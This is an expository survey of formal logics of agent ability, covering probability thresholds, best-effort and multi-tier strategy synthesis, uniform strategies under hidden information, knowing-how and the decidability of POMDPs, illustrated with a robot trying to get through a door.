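An obvious objection to thresholds is that choosing 0.95 rather than 0.94 is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.95, a robot with a 0.951 chance of getting in would count as able to get in and one with a 0.949 chance would not, although nobody could notice the difference in practice.

The logics avoid this problem by including the threshold in the claim. Both ATL-SA and the logic of Novák and Jamroga let the user choose the threshold, so "the robot can get in with probability at least 0.95 within five moves" is either true or false. The objection then applies only to "can" without a number, which may well be vague, like "tall". We can still compare probabilities of success, just as we can measure and compare people's heights.

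Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent can base the threshold on the values of success and failure. Suppose success is worth G, failure is worth −L, and doing nothing is worth 0. Relying on the agent is worthwhile on average if its probability of success is above L/(G + L). If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 0.9. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) also connects probability with reliance, in a logic where one agent may trust another with probability at least p. The paper distinguishes believing that the other agent is able to do a task from believing that it is willing to, and a person deciding whether to delegate needs to consider both.

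But a single probability does not distinguish between failures. With ten moves, the robot has the best chance of getting in if it jumps on its last move, but a failed jump would land it in the pit, while a failed push would only leave it outside. If getting in has value G and losing the robot in the pit has value −L, the last jump has an expected value of 0.9G − 0.1L and a last push has an expected value of 0.2G. The robot should therefore push if L is more than seven times G. In such cases the designer should use rewards, or set separate probability thresholds for getting in and for staying out of the pit.

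Accepting any positive chance of success, or requiring a probability of 1, would avoid the need to choose a number in between, but both have worse problems. If any positive chance is enough, a lucky jump counts as an ability. If the probability has to be 1, a one-in-a-million risk of falling from the ramp means the robot can't get in that way, yet with no deadline it can get through a door that opens once in a million pushes. A threshold of 0.95 with a sensible deadline gives the natural answer in all these cases.

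The more serious problem with thresholds is that an agent can be able to do each step of a task without being able to do them all in sequence. If an agent can guarantee that it reaches the next room, and from there can guarantee that it reaches the one after, then it can guarantee that it gets through both. The same holds for success with probability 1, but not for a threshold of 0.9. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten rooms in a row, with one jump to enter each, and each jump succeeds with probability 0.9. Its chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. To have a 0.9 chance of completing the route, it needs a chance of about 0.99 at each room.

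## What remains when no strategy guarantees the goal

Without the ramp, no strategy guarantees that the robot gets in, and its designer may not know how likely the door is to open. Computer scientists suggest two main approaches. The designer can assume something about the environment and look for a strategy that succeeds whenever the assumption is true. Or the designer can look for a strategy that no other strategy improves on, without estimating any probabilities.

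### Assumptions about the environment

Suppose the designer assumes that the door will eventually open if the robot keeps pushing it. Then the robot is certain to get in if it keeps pushing. Jumping still isn't certain to work, because the designer has assumed nothing about where the robot lands.

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) defines this kind of conditional guarantee. An environment rule specifies how the environment responds to everything the agent might do. An assumption E allows only the rules under which E holds whatever the agent does. A strategy enforces a goal under E if and only if it achieves the goal against every allowed rule. If E is trivially true, every rule is allowed, so enforcing a goal under E is the same as enforcing it without any assumption.

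We can also ask what assumption about the environment would let the agent succeed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann found a way to compute such an assumption for a goal that no strategy guarantees, and to make it as weak as possible. There may be more than one answer. The robot can succeed if the door eventually opens or if every jump lands, and neither assumption implies the other.

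### Making the assumption false

One way to use the assumption is to build it into the goal and look for a strategy that makes "if the assumption holds, then the agent achieves the goal" true in every run. An agent that can falsify the assumption can then satisfy this conditional without pursuing the goal, because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

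The formal example is a program that is supposed to grant every request at the next step. The designer assumes that the environment will keep sending requests forever, but won't repeat a request until the program has granted it. If the program never grants anything, the environment has to break this assumption, either by repeating a request that hasn't been granted or by no longer sending requests. The program therefore satisfies the conditional by doing nothing, because the assumption is false.

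Aminof and colleagues exclude this case by accepting an assumption only if some environment rule makes it true whatever the agent does. The program's designer would have to choose a different assumption, because a program that grants nothing can always falsify this one. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. A weaker alternative requires only that the agent never prevent the environment from meeting the assumption.

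Another remedy, from a widely used restricted form of synthesis, requires the program to keep its step-by-step obligations for as long as the environment keeps its own. This rules out the silent program, which breaks its obligation one step after the first request. But if the program only has to grant each request eventually, its silence doesn't break the obligation at any particular step, so the silent program is acceptable again.

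An assumption can also turn out to be false through no fault of the agent. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. Once 100 or more arrive, the system meets this requirement whatever it does, even if it stops serving planes altogether. We would prefer a system that still served as many as it could.

### Strategies that no other strategy improves on

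If no strategy guarantees the goal, even under the assumption, ordinary synthesis reports failure and returns nothing. Aminof and colleagues propose returning a strategy that at least doesn't needlessly prevent the agent from succeeding. They make this precise by comparing strategies:

- Strategy σ dominates strategy τ if and only if σ achieves the goal against every environment rule against which τ achieves it.
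- σ strictly dominates τ if and only if σ dominates τ and also succeeds against at least one rule against which τ fails.
- A strategy is best-effort if and only if no strategy strictly dominates it.

If there is an assumption, only the environment rules it allows count. Game theorists have long studied the same relation as "weak dominance", and they call strategies of the third kind "admissible".

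Suppose the robot without the ramp can also wait outside. Pushing forever strictly dominates waiting forever, because pushing gets the robot in whenever the door would open at some push, while waiting never gets it in.

Neither pushing forever nor jumping at once dominates the other. Only jumping works if the door never opens and every jump lands, and only pushing works if the door opens on the first push and every jump fails.

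No third strategy strictly dominates either of them. Under one environment rule, only an immediate jump works, so a strategy that does anything else first can't dominate jumping at once. Any strategy that differs from endless pushing does something else after some number of failed pushes. It fails under a rule where only a push at that step opens the door, whereas endless pushing succeeds.

Both strategies are therefore best-effort, and so is "push three times, then jump". With the original probabilities and no deadline, pushing forever is better than jumping at once, but dominance doesn't depend on how likely each environment rule is. Even a strategy that waits for a hundred moves and then jumps is best-effort, because under some rule a jump lands only at that moment.

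An assumption can determine which strategy is better. If we assume that the door eventually opens for a robot that keeps pushing, then pushing forever succeeds against every rule the assumption allows and strictly dominates jumping at once.

But the assumption has to limit the environment rules, not become part of the goal. Aminof and colleagues show why with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, whose captors make him load boxes onto a ship. They will dismantle him if he stops loading while boxes remain, or if the ship has to leave before he has finished. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. He can't guarantee his rescue, but if his captors keep to these rules, his best effort is to load whenever there are boxes, at least until he sees Luke or the ship has to leave.

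Now suppose his goal is the conditional "if my captors keep to the rules, I will be rescued". His captors might start with 40 kilograms of boxes and respond to what he does. If he loads nothing, they break the rules by leaving him alone, which makes the conditional true. If he starts loading, they send the ship away with boxes still on the pile and dismantle him, as the rules allow, which makes the conditional false. Because such captors are possible, no strategy that starts loading dominates one that doesn't. A best-effort strategy for the conditional may therefore begin by doing nothing, although this will certainly get him dismantled if his captors keep to the rules.

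### Dominant and good-enough strategies

Some researchers look for a dominant strategy, one that dominates every other. The robot without the ramp has none, since no strategy dominates both pushing forever and jumping immediately. According to Bloem and colleagues, Damm and Finkbeiner showed that dominant strategies are useful for systems with several components, because designers can sometimes construct a strategy for each component separately.

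*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) deals with a related notion, the good-enough strategy. Such a strategy has to achieve the goal for every sequence of inputs for which some sequence of outputs would achieve it. It may not exist either. For example, a program that must announce each day whether a customer will call the next day has no good-enough strategy.

### The value of a history

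There are usually infinitely many strategies and environment rules, so we can't check for dominance by comparing them one by one. Aminof and colleagues use an equivalent test that considers each history separately. If the agent follows σ and history h has occurred, the value of σ at h is:

- won (+1), if σ achieves the goal against every environment rule that could have led to h;
- lost (−1), if σ fails against every such rule;
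- open (0), otherwise.

The value of a history h is the highest value that any strategy has at h. A strategy is best-effort if and only if its value equals the value of the history at every history that can occur while the agent follows it.

Before the robot's first move, the highest value is "open" without the ramp and "won" with it.

| Strategy | Value at the start | Best-effort without the ramp | Best-effort with the ramp |
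|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | lost | no | no |
| Push twice, then wait forever | open | no | no |
| Push forever | open | yes | no |
| Jump at once | open | yes | no |
| Push three times, then jump | open | yes | no |
| Push three times, then use the ramp | won | | yes |

The second strategy shows why we have to check later histories too. At the start, it is as good as any other strategy without the ramp, because one of the two pushes might work. But after two failed pushes it waits forever, which is sure to fail even though the robot could still get in.

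To see why the test works, first suppose that a strategy has less than the highest value at some history. We can replace it from that point on with a strategy that has the highest value there, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. The new strategy keeps all the old successes and adds at least one, so it strictly dominates the old one.

Suppose σ passes the test, but another strategy τ succeeds against some environment rule where σ fails. Against this rule, the two strategies first choose different actions at some history. The value of that history must be "open", because τ can succeed from there while σ, which has the highest possible value, can fail. So σ also succeeds from there against some rule, and τ also fails against some rule. Since the two actions differ, a single environment rule can respond to σ's action so that σ succeeds and to τ's action so that τ fails. Therefore τ doesn't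 dominate σ.

Many strategies are best-effort for the same reason. As long as a history is open, two actions that both leave some chance of success can each be right under some environment rule.

### Why one always exists, and what it costs

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a best-effort strategy always exists in a planning problem. They start with any strategy and look for a history where it falls short of the highest value. From that history onwards, they replace it with a strategy that has the highest value, then repeat the process. The limit of these replacements is a best-effort strategy. There are only three values, so some strategy always has the highest one. With probabilities, there may be no best strategy, as with the door that became half as likely to open with each push.

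If some strategy enforces the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that enforce it. An enforcing strategy succeeds against every environment rule, so it strictly dominates any strategy that fails against even one. Pushing forever is therefore no longer best-effort when the robot has a ramp, even if it would succeed with probability 1.

We can compute a best-effort strategy by combining two simpler ones, the first from the backward calculation for enforceable goals and the second from searching for a path to the goal as if the environment were helpful. The agent follows the first strategy wherever it guarantees success, follows the second where success is possible but not guaranteed, and takes any available action where the goal is out of reach. For the robot without the ramp, the search can return either "always push" or "jump at once", since both could get it in with one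 move. A designer who wants to avoid the pit shouldn't let the algorithm choose between them.

In a paper subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", Aminof and colleagues show that best-effort synthesis for LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary synthesis. Their earlier work had implied only a 4EXPTIME upper bound. For planning problems, De Giacomo and colleagues find that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but only EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment description, which is usually much larger.

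Finding a best-effort strategy and finding a guaranteed one have the same worst-case complexity, but they can take different amounts of time in practice. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations and reports that the best one outperformed leading tools that look only for guaranteed strategies.

### Several tiers of goals

An agent may have an easy goal that it can guarantee and a harder one that it can only hope for. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, arrange such goals in tiers, so that every run that achieves a higher tier also achieves the lower ones. In their example, a cleaning robot can move freely between four offices, but has to pass through security gates to reach the labs. The building manager may close the gates at any time. The tiers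 are:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II and then Office D.

At first the robot can guarantee only the first tier. If it made its best effort for this tier alone, it could clean Office D and stop there, even with the gates open. If it made its best effort for the second tier alone, it might go to the lab first, get locked in, and never reach Office D.

The paper therefore defines an adaptive strategy, which always enforces the highest tier the agent can currently guarantee and, without giving up that guarantee, preserves the chance of reaching the highest further tier it can. The robot cleans Office D without passing through the gates, then goes on to Lab II if the gates are open. It gives up the third tier because cleaning the lab first would put the first tier at risk. The paper proves that an adaptive strategy always exists, and that the computation needed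 to find one grows only with the square of the number of tiers.

These results are for goals that an agent achieves within a finite run, but we can apply the same idea to the robot at the door over endless runs. The first tier is to stay out of the pit, and the second is to stay out of the pit and also get in. Without the ramp, the robot can guarantee the first tier only by never jumping. To keep the second tier possible, it must never permanently stop pushing. The tiers therefore rank pushing above jumping without using probabilities, because they reflect that the designer would rather have the robot outside than in the pit.

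### Groups of agents

When several agents act together, what counts as an agent's best effort depends on what the others will do. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) studies this for organisations that let software agents, typically based on language models, make some of the decisions in a business process. In its example, a traveller submits an expense claim as either customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims, and a manager decides on internal ones. The traveller wants approval. The handler wants to approve well-documented claims and to reject or return the others. The manager may decide either way.

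If each agent looks for a guaranteed strategy and assumes that the others do the same, there may be no solution or several conflicting ones. But if each makes its best effort and assumes that the others do too, there is a single solution that leaves everyone as much freedom as possible. Repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies until none are left produces this solution. In the example, the traveller submits well-documented claims as customer-facing and poorly documented ones as internal, because the handler would probably reject the poorly documented ones while the manager might still approve them. An agent's best effort for its own goal may therefore be something the organisation doesn't want.

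The paper also proposes monitoring the agents and raising an alarm when an agent's actions so far don't fit any of its permitted strategies. This would catch an agent that takes an irreversible step against its own goal, but not one that merely delays. A robot that has waited outside for a week may still be following a best-effort strategy, since it could push the door tomorrow.

### Is best effort a kind of ability?

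Every agent has a best-effort strategy, so having one can't be the same as being able to achieve the goal. A robot in the pit can't reach its goal whatever it does, so no strategy strictly dominates any other, and even doing nothing counts as a best effort. Also requiring that the goal still be possible would still be too weak, because an agent would then count as able to do anything it might possibly do, and a lucky jump would again be enough for ability.

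Best effort is a more plausible standard for an agent's policy. A robot that pushes forever in front of a ramp doesn't meet it. If a goal is enforceable, a best-effort policy will achieve it. When such a policy fails at a goal that isn't enforceable, we can't blame the agent for overlooking a strategy that would have been at least as good in every environment.

Best effort differs from the standard for a strong cyclic plan, which requires that the agent never lose its last chance of success. Jumping at once counts as best effort even though it fails this requirement. When there is a ramp, pushing forever is strong cyclic but not best-effort. Most designers would probably object more to the jump, because it risks losing the robot for good. Best effort permits it only because the door might never open.

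If the designer knows the probabilities in a finite MDP, the agent can meet both standards, best effort and best chance, by following a guaranteed strategy wherever one exists and otherwise maximising its probability of success. Without probabilities, best effort excludes clearly wasteful strategies, such as waiting forever, but the designer still needs an assumption or a second goal to choose between the door and the jump.

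## Whether the agent must know what to do

An agent may have a winning strategy and still fail because it can't tell which strategy that is. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) describes an agent in front of two doors. The agent knows that there is a treasure behind one and a monster behind the other, but not which is where. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2" is certain to reach the treasure, but the agent can't follow it because it can't tell whether the condition is true. It can't follow "go through the door that leads to the treasure" either, because it doesn't know which door that is. If one of the doors has a window, however, the agent can look through it and then follow the first plan.

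On this view, a winning strategy is an ability only if the agent can identify it and always has enough information to carry out the next step. The idea is about as old as the logical study of ability in artificial intelligence. Jamroga reports that in 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes suggested three senses in which a computer program "can" bring about a result:

1. Some subprogram would bring it about if it were in memory and running, whether or not the main program has any information about it.
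2. It follows from information in memory that this subprogram would work, by a proof that the main program is able to check.
3. The main program's usual problem-solving procedure would find the subprogram if it were given the goal.

Without a window, the agent at the doors can get the treasure only in the first sense.

### Moore's account

Robert Moore gave the first influential formal account. It uses K for "the agent knows that" and *Res(α, φ)* for "φ will be true after action α". We can then distinguish two claims about the doors:

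- *K(∃α Res(α, treasure))*: the agent knows that some action leads to the treasure.
- *∃α K(Res(α, treasure))*: there is a particular action that the agent knows leads to the treasure.

The first is true and the second is false. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. A detective has *de dicto* knowledge when she knows that somebody is the murderer, and *de re* knowledge when she knows who it is.

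Moore first considered defining ability by the second formula, so that an agent can achieve φ if there is an action that it knows will achieve φ. This is too demanding, because the agent would have to know its whole course of action in advance. Jamroga says that he could truthfully promise his publisher a finished book by the end of the month without knowing yet exactly what he would type. Moore therefore added a second way to be able to achieve φ:

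*Can φ if and only if, for some action α, the agent knows that α will achieve φ, or knows that after α it will be true that Can φ.*

An agent that doesn't know a safe's combination can still open the safe if it knows where to read the combination, because after reading it, the agent will know which numbers to enter.

Moore used possible worlds to give K a precise meaning. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that he treated the situations of the situation calculus as the worlds. In each situation s, there are some situations that the agent thinks it might be in, and *Know(φ, s)* means that φ is true in all of them. When the agent senses something, it rules out the situations in which the reading would have been different. Before the agent looks through the window, it considers two situations possible, and afterwards only one.

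### CanGet and Can

Lespérance and colleagues replace Moore's single action with a function σ that gives an action for every situation. Since a situation is a history, σ is a strategy. *OnPath(σ, s, s′)* means that an agent that follows σ from s will pass through s′. They then give two definitions:

*CanGet(φ, σ, s) ≝ ∃s′ ( OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Know(φ, s′) ∧ ∀t [ s ≤ t < s′ → ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, t) ] )*

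*Can(φ, s) ≝ ∃σ Know( CanGet(φ, σ, now), s )*

Here "now" stands for whichever situation the agent might be in. The first definition means that by following σ the agent reaches a situation where it knows the goal holds, and at every step before then it knows which action σ prescribes. The second means that there is a particular strategy σ such that the agent knows at the start that it can get to the goal by following σ.

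If the agent has no window to look through, the plan "go through door 1" fails the second definition because the agent thinks the treasure may be behind door 2. The plan "go through the door that leads to the treasure" fails the first because the agent doesn't know which door that is. If there is a window, the plan "look, then go through the door with the treasure" meets both definitions.

### Felling a tree

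The definitions also apply to tasks with no known limit on their length. Suppose an agent wants to chop down a tree. The tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but the agent doesn't know how many. It can check at any time whether the tree is down.

The agent can fell the tree by checking whether it is still standing, chopping if it is, and repeating until it is down. The agent always knows what to do next, because its next step depends only on what it has just done and seen. However many chops the tree needs, the agent will eventually make that many, check, and find the tree down. It knows all this at the start, so *Can* is true.

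Suppose instead that the agent can't check whether the tree is down. However many times it chops, it still considers it possible that the tree needs one more chop, so it never knows that the tree is down. *Can* is therefore false. Lespérance and colleagues believe theirs is the first account that is right in both cases.

The second verdict is less obvious than they suggest. An agent that can't check whether the tree is down could keep chopping. It would know its next action at every step, and the tree would fall. It counts as unable only because *CanGet* requires it to know that the goal holds. This requirement makes sense if the agent has to stop and do something else once the tree is down. But someone else waiting for the tree to fall would probably say that the agent was able to fell it.

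### Why the recursive definition fails

Moore's second definition suggests a simpler approach. Lespérance and colleagues prove that, if every action is always possible, *Can* satisfies a similar equation:

*Can(φ, s) ≡ Know(φ, s) ∨ ∃a Know( Can(φ, do(a, now)), s )*

Here *do(a, now)* is the situation after action a. In words, an agent can achieve a goal if and only if it knows that the goal already holds, or there is an action after which it knows that it will be able to achieve the goal. This is true, but it doesn't define ability, because it would also be true if every agent could achieve every goal.

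When the agent has full information, the solution is to take the smallest set of situations that meets such a condition. If we do the same here, the agent that can check the tree counts as unable to fell it. Let C be the set of situations in which the agent knows that the tree is down. C meets the condition because, outside C, there is no action that the agent knows will lead into C. The agent can't tell from a chop whether the tree is down, and a check might find the tree still standing. So the smallest set contains no situations outside C, and the agent starts outside C.

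An unlimited number of steps doesn't by itself make the smallest set wrong. The smallest set gave the right answer for the track, even when a forward move could carry the agent any distance, because the agent could then see how far it had to walk back. The woodcutter never learns a limit on the steps remaining. Each time it finds the tree standing, it could need one more chop or any higher number, as before.

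Defining ability by a number of steps doesn't help either. Under such a definition, an agent can achieve a goal if, for some number k, it knows that it can do so within k steps. This works for the doors, where two steps are enough, but not for the woodcutter, who knows that some number of chops is enough but doesn't know this of any specific number. Lespérance and colleagues leave open whether some other natural equation has *Can* as its smallest solution.

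### Following someone else's plan

An agent may be able to follow a plan that it couldn't have found itself. Lespérance and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can know how to execute a program that leaves some choices open. A "dumb" executor makes these choices arbitrarily, so it knows how to execute the program only if it would complete the program no matter what it chose. A "smart" executor looks ahead, so it needs only one way of making the choices that it knows would let it complete the program.

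A smart executor knows how to follow the instruction "look through the window, pick a door with the treasure behind it, and go through". A dumb one might pick the wrong door, so it needs the more explicit instruction "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1, otherwise go through door 2".

Knowing how in the dumb sense is useful for delegation. If Anna checks that Ben can execute her plan in this sense, he will achieve her goal if he tries, even without knowing why the plan works. For smart executors, planning in advance becomes trivial. Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve a goal if and only if it knows, in the smart sense, how to execute the program "until you know that the goal holds, do something". This program contains no advice, so the agent must find the right choices itself, and the theory assumes that a smart agent can.

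### Uniform strategies

Game logicians met a form of the same problem. In ordinary ATL, a strategy may prescribe any action in any state, even if the agent can't tell which state it is in. Jamroga illustrates this with a bank vault that opens with a code of 0 or 1. A guard sets the code every morning, and a wrong entry sets off the alarm. A robber who arrives later and doesn't know the code still has a winning strategy in ATL, which is to enter 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1.

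Adding "the robber knows that" in front of the ATL formula doesn't help. Before the guard sets the code, the robber knows exactly what state the bank is in and that a winning strategy exists, so the resulting logic implies that he can open the vault and knows that he can.

Most logicians now allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations that the agent can't tell apart. If q ∼ q′ means that states q and q′ look the same to the agent, a memoryless strategy s is uniform if and only if

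*q ∼ q′ implies s(q) = s(q′).*

For an agent with memory, the condition applies to histories. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and their states look the same at every step. The robber's strategy isn't uniform, because it prescribes different actions in two states that he can't distinguish. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, instead allow all strategies but design the logic so that a formula can express whether a strategy is uniform.

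### Objective and subjective ability

Uniformity doesn't ensure that the agent knows which strategy to use. In another of Jamroga's examples, a man at a shooting gallery wants to hit a rubber duck. The duck is in the left or the right cell, and he doesn't know which. Suppose it is on the left. "Shoot left whatever you see" is then a uniform strategy that hits the duck. The man could follow it, but he has no reason to prefer it to shooting right.

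Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, define the two resulting kinds of ability by where a strategy has to work:

- An agent has the objective ability to achieve a goal if some uniform strategy achieves it on every run from the actual state.
- It has the subjective ability if some uniform strategy achieves it on every run from every state that looks the same as the actual one.

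The man is objectively but not subjectively able to hit the duck with his next shot. If he can first look into the cells and remember what he saw, he is also subjectively able to hit it eventually.

If he has no memory, he can make sure that he will be able to hit the duck, yet he isn't able to hit it. He can look into the cells, and when he sees the duck, he can identify a strategy that will hit it. But a memoryless strategy that starts with looking would make him look again every time he was back in front of the cells, so he would go on looking forever.

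Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, each implying the one before. To see how they differ, suppose that in the robot example there is a ramp on one side of the door and a pit on the other, and the robot can't see which side is which. The table shows for each case whether the robot can guarantee getting inside.

| Case | Some strategy works | Some uniform strategy works | The robot knows that one works | There is one that the robot knows works |
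|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will soon place the ramp on one side, unseen | yes | no | no | no |
| The ramp is on the left, but for all the robot knows there is none | yes | yes | no | no |
| The ramp is on the left, but for all the robot knows it is on the right | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same, but the robot can look first | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second column corresponds to objective ability and the last to subjective ability. In the third case, the robot knows that either "go left" or "go right" will work, just as the agent at the doors knows that one door leads to the treasure.

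Subjective ability in these logics doesn't require the agent to notice that it has succeeded. If chopping is still possible and harmless after the tree has fallen, "always chop" is a uniform strategy that fells the tree from every state the woodcutter might be in. The woodcutter therefore has the subjective ability to fell the tree even when it can't check whether the tree is down, although Lespérance and colleagues conclude that it lacks the ability in that case.

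For a team, it also matters who knows the strategy. Jamroga describes a company that has to decide when and how to start production, but can't recognise the state of the market. One expert can recognise only an oligopoly, and another can recognise only a bad economy. When the market suits small and medium firms, neither expert alone can tell the company what to do, but by combining what they know they can find the right strategy, which the company can carry out but couldn't have found itself.

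### Knowing how without looking

Many plans have to work without any new information on the way. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, bases a logic on such plans, which planning researchers call conformant plans. His operator *Kh(ψ, φ)* means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. Its truth condition is:

*Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is a finite sequence of actions such that, from every state where ψ holds, the agent can carry out the whole sequence and every way of doing so ends in a state where φ holds.*

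The agent has to be able to carry out each step no matter what the earlier steps led to, as in De Giacomo and Lespérance's test of whether a sequence of steps forces a result.

Wang gives the example of a person who knows she is at one of several marked places on a floor plan, but not which one. Moving right and then up takes her to safety from every marked place. Moving right twice, or just moving up, works only from some. She therefore knows how to reach safety without knowing where she is. By contrast, a doctor may face a symptom with two possible causes and have two treatments, each of which cures only one of the causes. If he knows only the symptom, he doesn't know how to cure the patient, because no single sequence of actions works for both causes.

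The condition ψ helps with cases where someone knows how to do something but currently can't do it. A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, and a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake. Wang treats such claims as having an unstated condition, such as that the arm is healthy or the ingredients are there. The plan must also work every time, so a lucky success, such as happening to buy the winning lottery ticket, doesn't count as knowing how.

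If an agent knows how to get from p to r and from r to q, it also knows how to get from p to q, because it can join the two sequences. But, as with forcing, knowing how to achieve each of two goals doesn't imply knowing how to achieve both together.

Since the sequence is fixed in advance, it can't depend on what the agent sees. So under Wang's condition, the agent at the doors doesn't know how to reach the treasure even if there is a window, and the woodcutter doesn't know how to fell the tree even if it can check. The condition works for plans that an agent carries out without observing anything, but it is too strict for an agent that can look.

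### What hidden information costs

When strategies must be uniform, choosing an action in one state also fixes the action in every state that looks the same to the agent, possibly in a distant part of the model. The backward calculation can't choose an action for each state separately, as it can without uniformity, so we have to consider strategies as a whole. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations and has three actions in each has 3²⁰ memoryless uniform strategies, or about 3.5 billion.

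Jamroga describes a proof by Pierre-Yves Schobbens that this makes the problem hard even for one agent that only has to reach a goal. The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One can turn any formula into a game in which the agent visits places that each mention a variable and has to declare that variable true or false. Places that mention the same variable look alike, so an agent following a uniform strategy has to declare the same value in all of them. The agent then has a winning strategy if and only if the formula is satisfiable. No known method solves all satisfiability problems in polynomial time.

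| Problem | Full information | Hidden information, no memory | Hidden information, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL, complete list of transitions | P-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | undecidable |
| ATL, description by components | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| ATL*, complete list of transitions | 2EXPTIME-complete with memory | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions such as whether a formula is satisfiable. In the second row, the problem is easier when agents have hidden information and no memory than when they have full information. Jamroga suggests that this is partly because there are far fewer strategies to check when agents see less.

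The problem is undecidable for teams, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. A single agent with memory can keep track of the set of states it might be in, and a model with ten states has only 1,023 such sets, so the problem is decidable for a single agent, although it is EXPTIME-complete. In a team, each member also has to allow for what the others have seen, and there may be no limit on how much of the past matters.

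The first published proof is in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). ATL's inventors had already announced the result, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. The proof turns any program for a simple abstract computer into a game in which two agents play against a third. The two can keep a certain condition true forever if and only if the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues note in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) that the problem is undecidable even for the single formula "agents a and b can eventually reach p" in systems with three players.

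However, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is decidable for several classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the one below. An officer who sees everything a soldier sees would fit this pattern, but two soldiers who watch different streets would not.

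Researchers also look for methods that work on particular models. Belardinelli and colleagues wanted to check whether voters in the ThreeBallot election system can always vote as they like while appearing to obey someone who is coercing them. They replaced their model with a smaller one that satisfies the same formulas, and could then check elections with five voters and two candidates. Real elections are much larger, but an earlier analysis they cite could handle at most three voters and two candidates.

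In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) present an algorithm that may not find a perfect strategy. It starts with a strategy that would win with full information, which may choose different actions in states the agent can't tell apart. It repeatedly removes these conflicts while trying not to increase the range of possible outcomes. If it can't remove them all, it returns the best strategy it has found. On models where few states look alike, it found winning uniform strategies, which have no such conflicts, that the other methods tested consistently missed.

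### Hidden states and probabilities

Hidden information also causes problems when the environment follows fixed probabilities. In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state, only an observation, such as a camera image that several states could have produced. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it after every action and observation.

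For example, suppose the robot's door is equally likely to be loose or welded shut, and the robot can't see which. If the door is loose, each push opens it with probability 0.2, but a jump always ends in the pit. If it is welded, pushing never works, but a jump always lands inside. If the robot pushes up to n times and then jumps, its chance of getting in is

*1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ.*

This is about 0.946 for ten pushes and 0.994 for twenty. The robot can meet any threshold below 1 by pushing for long enough before it jumps. But no strategy succeeds with probability 1, because the door might be loose when the robot jumps, and a robot that never jumps fails if the door is welded. In a finite model where the agent sees the state, it always has a best strategy, so if it can meet every threshold below 1, it can also succeed with probability 1.

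With each failed push, the robot becomes more confident that the door is welded, so it never has the same belief twice. A model with finitely many states can therefore lead to infinitely many beliefs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives this as the intuition behind a theorem by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon. A planner may have to check infinitely many plans to determine whether any is good enough.

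*A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) states the theorem that no algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability at least τ. If τ is exactly 1, the question is decidable. The theorem holds for agents that observe nothing while acting, so it also holds for POMDPs, which include such agents as a special case. A claim such as "the robot can get in with probability at least 0.95" is still either true or false, but there may be no general way to find out which. Threshold accounts of ability don't face this limit when the agent can see the state.

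Limiting the agent's memory makes these questions easier only if the limit is strict. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) reports that questions about probability thresholds remain undecidable even if the agent must use finite memory, since that memory can be of any size. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that, for strategies with small memory, deciding whether an agent can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete.

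### Hidden facts and uncertain outcomes together

The account of Lespérance and colleagues allows for hidden facts but assumes that every action has only one result in a given situation. The woodcutter doesn't know how many chops the tree needs, but the number is fixed from the start. In De Giacomo and Lespérance's 2021 calculus, actions have uncertain outcomes but the agent has complete information at the start. Many tasks involve both hidden facts and uncertain outcomes. For example, a robot may not know where the ramp is and may also slip on it.

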